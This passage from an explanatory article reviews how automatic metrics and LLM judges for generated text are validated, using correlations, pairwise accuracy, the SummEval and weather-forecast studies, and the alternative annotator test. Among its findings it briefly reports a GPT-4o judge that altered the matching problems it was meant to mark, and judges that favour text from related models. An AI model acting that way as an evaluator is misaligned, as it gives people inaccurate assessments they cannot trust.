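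This may not matter to someone who only wants to rank the answers. But if an answer needs six points to pass, the judge will pass some that should fail. A study should therefore report the average difference between the metric's scores and the gold standard's when they share a scale, and the rate of each kind of error when the metric makes yes-or-no decisions.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change r either. In the 2024 lecture, Reiter asked whether a text with a metric score of 0.4 has twice as many errors as one with 0.8, or takes twice as long to correct. A high correlation doesn't answer that, so researchers would have to plot the scores against the error counts or editing times.

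### Counting correctly ordered pairs

Developers mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so a natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of all system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, show that without ties, pairwise accuracy is Kendall's τ rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

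Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret than a correlation, and it sometimes makes a metric look worse. For 11 German-to-English systems in the 2017 contest, Wei reports a high Pearson correlation of 0.923 between BLEU and human ratings. But Kendall's τ was 0.564, so the pairwise accuracy was 78%, and BLEU put 12 of the 55 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

Pairwise accuracy treats a large difference between two systems the same as a negligible one. It is also coarse. For 14 English-to-German systems in the 2022 contest, 21 metrics received only 11 different scores, and five of the metrics had the same score.

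Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, the measure used in the 2025 contest. For each pair, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual sentences many times, and finds how often this produces a difference at least as favourable to the first system as the real one. That share, p, is close to 0 when the first system is clearly better, close to 1 when the second is, and about 0.5 when they are level. The program calculates p once from the human ratings and once from the metric, and the pair contributes

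1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average of these values over all pairs. Suppose people rate the first system slightly higher, with a p of 0.45, and the metric scores the second slightly higher, with a p of 0.55. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as a mistake, though neither difference is significant. The soft version gives 0.90. If people rate the two systems equally, with a p of 0.5, and the metric scores one much higher, with a p of 0.01, the soft version gives 0.51.

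In data from two years of contests, the number of statistically significant differences between metrics was 31% higher with the new measure than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The new measure's results also depended less on which systems took part. The contest organisers adopted it in 2024.

Ties matter more for single texts, because two translations often get the same rating. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes counting a pair as correct if the metric ranks the two texts correctly or correctly predicts a tie. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) instead rate a metric by how many human judgments it can save when researchers combine it with human evaluation.

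The contests' history suggests that no single measure is enough. They began with Spearman's coefficient, which ignores the size of differences, and moved to Pearson's, which outliers can distort. Pairwise accuracy reduced the influence of outliers but, as Thompson and colleagues note, ignored the size of differences again. Oliva and colleagues found that validation studies also vary in their tasks, significance tests and human judgments, which makes published figures hard to compare. Reiter prefers Spearman's coefficient and Wei prefers Pearson's, but either fits Reiter's advice that researchers report at least one standard correlation and add any measure they think is better.

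### Reliability and several kinds of validity

In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted methods from educational testing, which has a longer history of judging measurements, to generated text. Their framework, MetricEval, distinguishes reliability, which random error reduces, from validity, which systematic error reduces.

MetricEval divides reliability into stability and consistency. Stability is whether a metric gives the same outputs the same scores when someone runs it again. ROUGE always does, but an LLM judge may not. Consistency is whether different texts in the test set lead to similar conclusions about the systems. A standard formula turns either figure into a margin of error:

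standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

On SummEval, the systems' rescaled METEOR scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a consistency of 0.966, which gives a standard error of 0.07. Xiao and colleagues advise paying little attention to a difference of less than 0.07 between two systems. The standard error of a difference is larger, about 0.10 if the errors are independent, because both scores contain error.

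An ordinary validation study measures how well a metric agrees with a trusted evaluation, which MetricEval calls concurrent validity. The framework adds construct validity, or whether the score reflects the intended quality. Two measures of coherence should agree (convergent validity), and a measure of coherence should agree less with measures of other qualities (divergent validity). Researchers can check both with a table of correlations between several qualities, each measured in several ways.

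When Xiao and colleagues did this with G-Eval, an LLM judge using GPT-4, its coherence score had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with experts' ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance. The data cover only 17 systems, so the gap amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems and could be chance. Still, the results give no sign that the score measures coherence in particular, and readers could not have seen this from the 0.65 alone.

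The experts had a similar problem. Each expert's coherence ratings correlated with their own relevance ratings at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as closely as different experts' coherence ratings correlated with each other. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may partly have been rating one quality under two names, and warn that metrics validated on such ratings could also fail to distinguish the two qualities.

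In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply seven kinds of validity to LLM judges and observe that early studies mainly tested one, agreement with existing human ratings. Two of the others match concerns from the research on BLEU and COMET. Predictive validity is whether scores predict something that matters outside the test, which is Reiter's original question. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure, such as developers training translation systems to score well on COMET.

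Researchers can also test validity by editing texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, and change it when an edit changes the correct answer, for example by removing the conditions under which an effect occurred. The judges were set to keep their verdicts after at least 90% of the style edits. They kept them after 94.5% on average, but changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct answer. The same method would expose a metric whose score barely changes when a morphine dose is edited from 5 mg to 50 mg, even if tenfold overdoses were too rare in the test set to affect the correlation.

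Some reliability statistics from measurement theory need no human ratings, but they can also mislead. Zhu calculated one from the judge's marks on the science answers and got 0.522. The correct marks gave 0.523. The statistic mainly reflected how Zhu had built the set of answers, so anyone using it to assess the judge would have rated a perfect marker just as poorly.

### Publishing the results

Reiter asks researchers to describe the texts, the procedure and the analysis fully, and to give numbers as well as graphs. He also asks them to archive the data and to say clearly when a result has appeared before, so that a later review doesn't count it twice. The WMT studies meet almost all of his requirements, while a 2017 study by Sharma and colleagues meets only about half.

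An archive lets other people recalculate a correlation with a different coefficient, remove an outlier, or analyze one type of system separately. Deutsch and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Narayanan all used the public SummEval ratings.

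## A worked validation: computer-written weather forecasts

In a 2009 paper, Reiter and Belz tested whether five automatic metrics could predict people's ratings of wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In 2017 Reiter called the study the most thorough validation he knew of in NLG. The paper includes every system's average scores, so readers can redo the main calculations. Reiter and Belz also report most of the study's flaws, so readers can see what can go wrong in a validation.

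They chose weather forecasts mainly because, in 2006, they knew of no other subject for which they could get several generators that did the same job with different technologies.

### The forecasts and the generators

The data came from SUMTIME-METEO, a collection of 1,045 marine forecasts that professional forecasters wrote for real clients between June 2000 and May 2002. According to the ACL Wiki, each forecast is paired with the numerical weather predictions that the forecaster had looked at. The language is very simple. The wind descriptions use only about 90 word forms, not counting numbers and wind directions.

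For 5 October 2000, the forecaster reported a south-south-westerly wind (SSW) of 16 to 20 knots at 06:00, a change to south-south-east (SSE) at an unstated time, and a variable wind of 4 to 8 knots by the end of the day. The table shows how the forecaster and two of the programs worded this, with one forecast per column. "Backing" means the wind shifts anticlockwise.

| Part of the forecast | Human forecaster | SUMTIME-Hybrid | pCRU-greedy |
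|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at 06:00 | SSW 16-20 | SSW 16-20 | SSW 16-20 |
| Change of direction | gradually backing SSE | gradually backing SSE | backing SSE for a time |
| Final wind | then falling variable 4-8 | then becoming variable 10 or less | then falling variable 4-8 |
| Time of final wind | by late evening | by midnight | by late evening |

Reiter's group at Aberdeen developed SUMTIME, which uses hand-written rules. One part analyses the numbers and decides which changes to mention, and another chooses the words. Forecasters used it to draft forecasts, which they edited before sending them to clients. SUMTIME-Hybrid takes its content from the human forecast and runs only the part that chooses the words.

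The statistical programs, called pCRU generators, also take their content from the human forecast. Belz's *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models* describes how a set of rules lists the phrasings that occur in the collection and the software estimates how likely forecasters are to use each one. For example, the rules included seven ways to introduce the speed of gusts, and one training run gave "gusts" a probability of 86% and "with gusts to" 9%.

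pCRU-greedy takes the most likely option at every step, so it always writes "gusts". pCRU-roulette draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, so it writes "gusts" about 86% of the time. Two simpler versions served as baselines. pCRU-2gram generates every possible forecast and keeps the one whose word pairs are most typical of the collection, and pCRU-random picks phrasings without regard to how common they are.

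The last system, Template, was a flowchart that one of the forecasters had given the SUMTIME team. It adds a phrase whenever the wind has changed by a set amount, such as 5 knots in speed, since the last mention. Nobody turned it into software, so the researchers applied it by hand. They also included the original human forecasts, the corpus texts, as if another system had written them.

The five metrics were BLEU, NIST, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-SU4 and, as a simple baseline, edit distance. ROUGE-SU4 also counts word pairs with up to four other words between them. Reiter and Belz calculated only system-level correlations.

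### Experiment 1: one score for quality

The first experiment tested wording alone, so it left out Template and the full version of SUMTIME, which choose their own content. Nine experts and 21 non-experts gave each text a single score from 0 to 5 for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. The experts had experience reading forecasts for oil rigs, and the non-experts were friends, relatives and colleagues. Only the experts saw the weather data behind each forecast.

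| System | Experts | Non-experts | BLEU | NIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SUMTIME-Hybrid | 3.82 | 3.90 | 0.584 | 6.382 |
| pCRU-greedy | 3.59 | 3.51 | 0.694 | 6.871 |
| Corpus texts (human) | 3.22 | 3.62 | 0.951 | 8.705 |
| pCRU-roulette | 3.11 | 3.49 | 0.563 | 6.206 |
| pCRU-2gram | 2.68 | 3.29 | 0.598 | 5.925 |
| pCRU-random | 2.43 | 2.51 | 0.355 | 4.608 |

The corpus texts have a nearly perfect BLEU score, although the experts placed them third. They score so high because the references were edited versions of the corpus texts themselves. Reiter and Belz asked three meteorologists to rewrite the corpus texts and improve them as they saw fit, which kept the content the same. Sometimes the meteorologists changed very little. For 5 October, one changed only "4-8" to "04-08".

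Leaving out the corpus texts raised BLEU's correlation with the experts from 0.461 to 0.700 and NIST's from 0.534 to 0.836. There was a good reason to leave them out, but Reiter and Belz labelled the analysis post hoc, meaning they had not planned it in advance. That makes it weaker evidence, because researchers who can drop a system after seeing the results can often find a reason to drop an inconvenient one.

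The correlation also depended on how many people had written references. Belz and Reiter had published the same ratings in 2006, when they had references from only two meteorologists. BLEU's correlation with the experts' ratings, excluding the corpus texts, was 0.791 at that point. Adding the third meteorologist's references lowered it to 0.700, from the middle of Reiter's medium band to its bottom edge, while NIST's correlation hardly changed.

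All five metrics scored pCRU-greedy above SUMTIME-Hybrid, which both groups of raters ranked first. The forecasts for 5 October show why. If a range such as 16-20 counts as one word, BLEU's formula gives pCRU-greedy's text about 0.5 against the three references and SUMTIME-Hybrid's about 0.4. Most of SUMTIME-Hybrid's mismatches are at the end, where its text has "10 or less by midnight" and the references have "by late evening".

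SUMTIME lost points for using "by midnight", which occurs only 184 times in the collection, while "later" occurs 837 times and "by late evening" 327 times. SUMTIME's developers had chosen "by midnight" to help readers, who disliked "later", which means something else in another type of forecast, and were unsure how to interpret "by evening" and similar phrases.

Metrics also penalise variety. The experts preferred pCRU-roulette, which varies its phrasing, to pCRU-2gram, which keeps to typical word pairs, but BLEU scored pCRU-2gram higher. Belz and Reiter note that more references would help only up to a point, because some phrasing will always be the most common and a program will lose points for using any other.

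The experts' ratings also had a flaw, because each expert rated a random selection of texts, whereas the non-experts followed a Latin square. One expert, whose average score was 4.17 compared with 3.06 for the whole group, rated four texts from pCRU-greedy but only one from SUMTIME-Hybrid. This may have inflated pCRU-greedy's average.

One finding from 2006 favours metrics. On average, a single expert's scores correlated with the expert average at 0.799, slightly below NIST's 0.822. Belz and Reiter concluded that a researcher with good references and only one or two experts might get a more accurate result from NIST. With five systems, the difference between the two correlations means little, but it is fair to compare a metric with the small panel a project could afford.

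### Experiment 2: clarity and accuracy

Reiter and Belz corrected several of these problems in a second experiment, with 14 new experts and 14 new dates. Each expert rated two texts from each system, and two experts rated each system's text for each date. They gave each text two scores from 1 to 7, one for clarity and readability and one for accuracy and appropriateness. The three meteorologists wrote new references from the weather data without seeing the corpus texts.

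This experiment added SUMTIME's full version and Template, and dropped pCRU-2gram. BLEU scores were much lower than before, because forecasters who start from raw numbers choose different facts as well as different words.

The table gives the published averages and the steps for calculating Pearson's r for BLEU. The seven systems have a mean BLEU score of 0.204, a mean clarity rating of 4.451 and a mean accuracy rating of 4.229. SUMTIME is 0.017 below the mean for BLEU and 0.589 above the mean for clarity, so the product of the two differences is −0.017 × 0.589, or −0.0100.

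| System | BLEU | Clarity | Accuracy | Product for clarity | Product for accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SUMTIME | 0.187 | 5.04 | 5.07 | −0.0100 | −0.0143 |
| pCRU-greedy | 0.244 | 4.79 | 4.32 | 0.0135 | 0.0037 |
| SUMTIME-Hybrid | 0.281 | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.0122 | −0.0207 |
| pCRU-roulette | 0.221 | 4.54 | 3.89 | 0.0015 | −0.0058 |
| Corpus texts (human) | 0.227 | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.0011 | −0.0027 |
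| Template | 0.106 | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.0403 | −0.0227 |
| pCRU-random | 0.162 | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.0341 | 0.0184 |

The products add up to 0.093 for clarity and −0.044 for accuracy. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.0200 for BLEU, 1.324 for clarity and 1.163 for accuracy. So:

r (BLEU, clarity) = 0.093 / √(0.0200 × 1.324) = 0.57

r (BLEU, accuracy) = −0.044 / √(0.0200 × 1.163) = −0.29

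Reiter and Belz give 0.577 and −0.281. The small differences arise because the printed scores are rounded.

Most of the positive correlation with clarity comes from Template and pCRU-random, which contribute 0.074 of the 0.093. People found these two systems the least clear, and they also had the two lowest BLEU scores. BLEU was much less useful for comparing the other five systems. The experts rated SUMTIME best for both clarity and accuracy, but it ranked fifth by BLEU score.

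SUMTIME's high ratings were probably not peculiar to these 14 experts. Reiter and his colleagues had already tested it with 72 regular readers of marine forecasts (*Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, 2005). In Reiter's summary, these readers found SUMTIME's text more appropriate than the human forecaster's in 43% of comparisons and less appropriate in 27%, and had no preference in the rest.

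SUMTIME and Template were the only systems that chose their own content. The experts rated them the two most accurate, but BLEU, which can't measure how well a system chooses facts, ranked one fifth and the other last.

One objection to averaging ratings is that the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Reiter and Belz therefore also ran a test without averages. Wherever the experts significantly preferred one system to another, they checked whether each metric scored that system higher. BLEU agreed with the experts in all three such comparisons for clarity, but in only one of four for accuracy. In the other three, it gave a higher score to a system that the experts had found significantly less accurate than SUMTIME.

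However, the accuracy ratings depended on more than content. Five of the systems worked from the same content, yet their average accuracy ranged from 3.79 to 4.32. Across all 196 pairs of ratings, clarity and accuracy correlated at 0.58. Reiter and Belz couldn't tell whether the experts had failed to separate the two qualities or whether systems good at one tended to be good at the other.

### Systems with the same content

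When Reiter and Belz kept only the five systems that shared the same content, BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.858, which is in Reiter's high band. NIST and edit distance correlated even more strongly. The last column of the table below shows the correlations when pCRU-random is also removed, calculated from the published averages.

| Metric | Accuracy, all seven | Clarity, all seven | Clarity, same content | Clarity, same content without pCRU-random |
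|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIST | −0.118 | 0.701 | 0.959 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | −0.281 | 0.577 | 0.858 | 0.33 |
| Edit distance | −0.286 | 0.571 | 0.969 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | −0.308 | 0.431 | 0.550 | −0.22 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.375 | 0.401 | 0.549 | −0.25 |

The high correlations depend heavily on one deliberately bad system, which picks its phrasing at random. The other four had clarity ratings between 4.50 and 4.79, and the experts' ratings showed no significant differences among them. A correlation over four such similar systems is mostly noise, so the last column doesn't prove that the metrics fail on good systems. But the 0.858 is mainly evidence that BLEU can detect random phrasing, which developers seldom need a metric to detect.

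No metric correlated significantly with accuracy in any version of the analysis. With only seven systems, the lack of significance is weak evidence, but the confidence intervals are stronger evidence. Using the Fisher method, the 95% interval for BLEU's correlation with accuracy runs from −0.85 to 0.60, and the interval for NIST, which did best, has an upper end just under 0.70. Even at the upper ends of their intervals, none of the five metrics reaches Reiter's medium band for predicting accuracy across all seven systems.

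The metrics were better at predicting ease of reading, which readers seem to value less than accuracy. In the 2005 test, readers compared two forecasts and said which was easier to read, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate overall. When they found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate, they judged the more accurate one more appropriate 55% of the time and the easier one 18% of the time, and had no overall preference 27% of the time.

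### What Reiter and Belz advised

Reiter and Belz acknowledged that their statistics were weak. They used one-tailed tests, which look for a relationship in only one direction, and did not correct for testing several metrics. None of their correlations would be significant under a two-tailed test with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests (five metrics and two kinds of rating). The closest was edit distance, whose correlation with clarity was 0.969 across five systems, just below the required 0.974. They believed the correlations were real, but wanted larger experiments to confirm them.

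Larger experiments would have been hard to arrange. Recruiting the 72 readers for the 2005 test of SUMTIME took a few weeks, but recruiting the 23 experts for the two validation experiments took several months, although the task they were given was about as long. People were more eager to try a system they might use than to help compare evaluation methods.

Reiter and Belz also considered their reliance on ratings a major weakness, since nobody had checked whether clear forecasts led to better decisions on an oil rig. They knew of only one set of studies that compared ratings of computer-generated text with success at a task. Those studies tested phrases that identify an object. Systems rated higher for content helped people pick the right object more often, and systems rated higher for language helped them pick it faster. These results are encouraging, but finding an object in a picture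 is much simpler than planning work at sea.

They concluded that researchers could use metrics, with caution, to judge the language of short, simple texts like these forecasts, preferably when all the systems express the same content. NIST was perhaps the best of the five for this. The metrics should supplement human evaluation, for instance by giving developers feedback in the months before a large study with people. They advised against using any of the five to judge content or to test whether a system is effective.

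Reiter and Belz also warned developers against letting software adjust a generator to raise its score, a common practice in translation at the time. The SUMTIME results suggest that such software would probably replace "by midnight" with "by late evening" because that would raise the score, even though readers found "by late evening" harder to interpret.

The study does well by Reiter's later advice on including varied technology and reporting methods and numbers. But it has fewer than the ten or more systems his lecture slides recommend, and it relies on laboratory ratings, which in 2017 he called the weakest form of human evaluation. He thought the results supported using BLEU, at best, to give developers quick feedback.

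### A later test with ten systems

In *System Building Cost vs. Output Quality in Data-To-Text Generation*, Belz and Kow (2009) cited the 2006 correlations as a reason for using BLEU and NIST to evaluate ten wind forecast generators. Six were existing systems, including SUMTIME-Hybrid. The other four were new and mostly built automatically, two of them with statistical machine translation software. The forecasts came from the same collection as before, so the conditions for applying the earlier validation were about as good as they could be.

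Belz and Kow also asked 22 university colleagues to rate the forecasts from 1 to 7. SUMTIME-Hybrid came first for both clarity (6.06) and readability (6.18). On the full test data, BLEU ranked it eighth of the ten, one place below a translation-based system with a clarity rating of only 3.70. That system's forecast for 5 October 2000 began "less SSW 16-20 soon backing SSE by end of then falling".

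Like Systran in the earlier test, SUMTIME was a rule-based program competing with systems that had learned from the same collection that supplied the references. Its rules sometimes deliberately departed from the habits of the forecasters who wrote that collection.

For the 22 forecasts that people rated, the published averages give a correlation of 0.72 between BLEU and clarity across the ten generators, which is in Reiter's medium band. The correlation is this high because BLEU gave low scores to some of the worst systems and high scores to three good ones. But a company that used BLEU to choose a generator would have rejected the one that people liked best, and the correlation alone would not have revealed this.

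Researchers continued to use the metric on this data, but alongside human ratings. In 2009, Belz released *Prodigy-METEO*, a version of the collection for comparing new generators that gives every system the same content to express. Its release notes describe evaluation by BLEU and by human ratings of fluency and clarity, which is close to the limited use that the two experiments support.

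## Validating a language model used as a judge

Each metric in the wind forecast study computed one fixed quantity, so nobody could use BLEU to find out whether a forecast would help someone plan a day's work on a rig. A researcher can ask an LLM judge any question that fits in a prompt, without a reference text, and can get empathy scores within seconds by replacing "fluency" with "empathy" in the instructions.

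*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. The judges rated accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. In one case, the judge rated whether a program simulating a person with dementia forgot things plausibly. All but two studies set up the judge at least partly by writing a prompt.

Asking a language model to judge a new criterion in effect creates a new metric. Evidence that the model judges fluency well is weak evidence that it judges empathy well. Users can easily assume that the model works for any criterion, because it nearly always returns a score.

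### What to fix before the study

BLEU is a formula that anyone can run again in ten years, but a study of an LLM judge tests one combination of model, prompt, scale and criterion. Researchers should therefore settle all four before they collect results. They should also record what material the judge sees and how many runs they average.

Researchers need to name the exact version of the model they validate, because a company can change the model it offers under the same name. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) warn that closed models may be retrained or retired at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible.

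Small changes to the prompt can also reverse a result. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested whether models could replace human annotators, with and without four worked examples in the prompt. When rating news summaries, GPT-4o-mini could replace none of the annotators without the examples and 77% of them, on average, with the examples. When GPT-4o rated emotional support for queer teenagers, adding the examples lowered the share from 55% to 3%.

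Changing the scale from 1–5 to pass or fail adds a cut-off that the earlier study didn't test. Li and colleagues mention an LLM examiner in medical education that marked leniently until instructed to be stricter.

Whether a model can replace human annotators depends on the criterion, even when the texts or images stay the same. Calderon and colleagues found that every model they tried on photographs of skin lesions could replace annotators for questions about colour, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

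A judge can also fail when only the material it evaluates changes. In one study in the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

If researchers have kept the texts and the human ratings, they can recheck a judge after a change of model or prompt without collecting new ratings. They run the new judge on the same texts and recalculate its agreement with the human ratings. They should keep the ratings private if they can, because Calderon and colleagues warn that models may have seen popular public datasets in training. A new criterion or a new kind of text requires new human ratings.

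### Agreement from task to task

Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people have rated. They ran 11 models on it, usually with the instructions the human raters had received. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average agreement. Where several people had rated the same items, the last column shows how well a single rater agreed with their combined judgment.

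| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Following instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English-to-German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
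| Chinese-to-English translation, 2023 | Spearman | 0.17 | – |

GPT-4o did about as well as one person on three of these tasks and much worse on others. How hard the tasks are for people doesn't fully explain the difference. For example, human raters agreed moderately well about the conversations on set topics, but GPT-4o's kappa was close to zero.

Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to restrictions that make models refuse sensitive questions. They replaced unusable answers with random ones, which would pull agreement towards zero but would not be expected to push it below zero. GPT-4o's agreement was below zero, so it must also have disagreed with the raters in some systematic way.

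No model was best at everything. On SummEval's news summaries, the open model Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54 and GPT-4o only 0.35. All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is a concern for NLG because that is the kind of text it produces. But the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

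The healthcare review found a similar spread. The correlation between judge and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 0.69, just below Reiter's medium band. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a checklist for psychosocial safety, and GPT-4 reached 0.92 on clinical interviewing skills, but GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. Studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published, so the true median could be lower.

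"Agreement with experts" can mean different things. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easier because the more the experts disagree, the more answers count as correct.

Two judges can also have different weaknesses. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, used a very small language model, a version of GPT-2, to generate three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people and two small open judge models then scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives each judge model's Pearson correlation with the average human score.

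| Type of question | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A researcher who validated Llama-3-8B on factual questions and then used it on mathematics would have got almost worthless scores. With 60 answers per category, the 95% intervals (Fisher method) for its correlation with human ratings are 0.40 to 0.74 on factual questions and −0.23 to 0.28 on mathematics, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Noisy human ratings are also an unlikely cause, because the nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97.

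Both judges are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the answers they scored were often very poor, so these figures don't indicate how well a leading model would do. But they show that a researcher can't use one judge's results to predict which tasks will be hard for another judge.

### Stable scores and hidden biases

A judge can give steady scores over repeated runs and still agree poorly with humans, though researchers sometimes treat steadiness as a sign of quality. In Tiwari's experiment, Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their overall correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama was steadier but less accurate, missing the human average by a mean of 28 points out of 100, compared with 19 for Qwen. Both tended to score too high.

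Checking one language model judge against another doesn't show that either predicts human judgment. The two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more strongly than either did with people, possibly because both responded to the same irrelevant features of the answers.

Li and colleagues list some well-known biases of language models used as judges, which tend to favour the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. A judge from the same family as the system under test was probably trained on similar data, so it may miss the system's errors.

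Researchers can reduce the order effect by showing each pair of answers in both orders and counting a tie if the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times. They can also control for length, combine judges from different companies, or hide the names of the systems, though hiding names doesn't remove blind spots the judge shares with those systems.

A judge can be biased towards one system and still correlate highly with human ratings. In a hypothetical test, ten systems have human ratings that rise in equal steps from 2.0 to 3.8. The judge reproduces every rating except that of the sixth-best system, which is built on the judge's own model and receives an extra half point. That system rises to fourth place, but the correlation is still 0.97. A validation study should therefore include systems related to the judge and report the average error for each system separately.

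Judges also make mistakes that no overlap metric could make. The healthcare review describes a GPT-4o judge that changed the matching problems it was supposed to mark. In one study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at detecting invented facts, and on some criteria they correlated less well with experts than BERTScore did.

### Exaggerated differences between systems

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, collected 413 business questions, such as how to handle a personnel decision under German law, from 47 experts. Six leading models answered them, and two experts graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then did the same grading.

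| System | Experts' average | Judge's average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

By the usual statistics, the judge's averages agree closely with the experts'. The judge ranked all six systems in the same order, and the correlation is 0.99. Both columns average 3.65, so the judge was neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the gap between the best and worst systems is 1.10 points for the experts and 1.82 for the judge, which is 65% wider.

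The wider gap could mislead a company deciding whether the best system is worth a higher price, or whether a cheap one is good enough. If the company required an average score of at least 3, Mistral Large would pass on the experts' scores but fail on the judge's.

### Cases that only the judge finds hard

A company might use a language model to judge routine texts and have people judge the difficult ones. This works only if someone can predict which texts the model is likely to misjudge, and human intuition may be a poor guide to that.

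Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with SummEval, using 17 open models as judges. They borrowed a method from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the score that a rater will give:

ln[ P(score c + 1) / P(score c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to move up from score c. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings, then measured how far the actual scores were from the predicted ones. If the model predicts 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 for three raters who give 5, 2 and 4, the differences are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, which average 0.87. A high average means something about the summary and criterion made the ratings erratic.

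In the comparison most favourable to the judges, which used only the seven larger models and the three human experts, the judges agreed fairly well with the experts about which summaries were good, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between their quality estimates. There was almost no relationship between the cases each group found hard (a correlation of 0.09 on the difficulty measure).

The difference between the judges and the human raters depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its difficulty was above the median for that group of raters. With all the judges and all eight human raters included, 75% of the cases rated for consistency with the source article were hard for the judges, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people.

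Erratic scores aren't necessarily wrong, and the largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so bigger models may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that validating a judge on a few clear-cut examples is risky, because examples that look easy to a person may not be easy for the judge.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't tell a researcher whether a judge is good enough to replace people, since people also disagree. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares the judge with individual annotators instead. It works as follows:

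1. At least three people annotate the same texts, and the judge annotates them too. Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 texts.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each text, the researcher measures how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the person left out matches them. With labels, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. With numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
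3. Each text gets a value d, which is 1 if the person matched the others better, −1 if the judge did, and 0 for a tie.
4. The researcher tests whether the average of d is significantly below an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this with each person left out in turn, and corrects for the number of tests.
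6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. The share is its winning rate.

With n texts, an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test in step 4 uses

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose three doctors and a language model judge label 100 generated medical notes as "safe" or "needs correcting". All four agree on 65 notes. The judge disagrees with all three doctors on 16. Doctor A is the odd one out on 10 notes, B on 8 and C on 1.

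When the researcher leaves out A, the other two doctors side with A on the 16 notes and with the judge on the 10, and the remaining notes are ties, so d averages (16 − 10)/100, or 0.06. Its standard deviation is 0.51, which gives a standard error of 0.051. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, t is (0.06 − 0.2)/0.051, or −2.75.

| Doctor left out | Average of d | t | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
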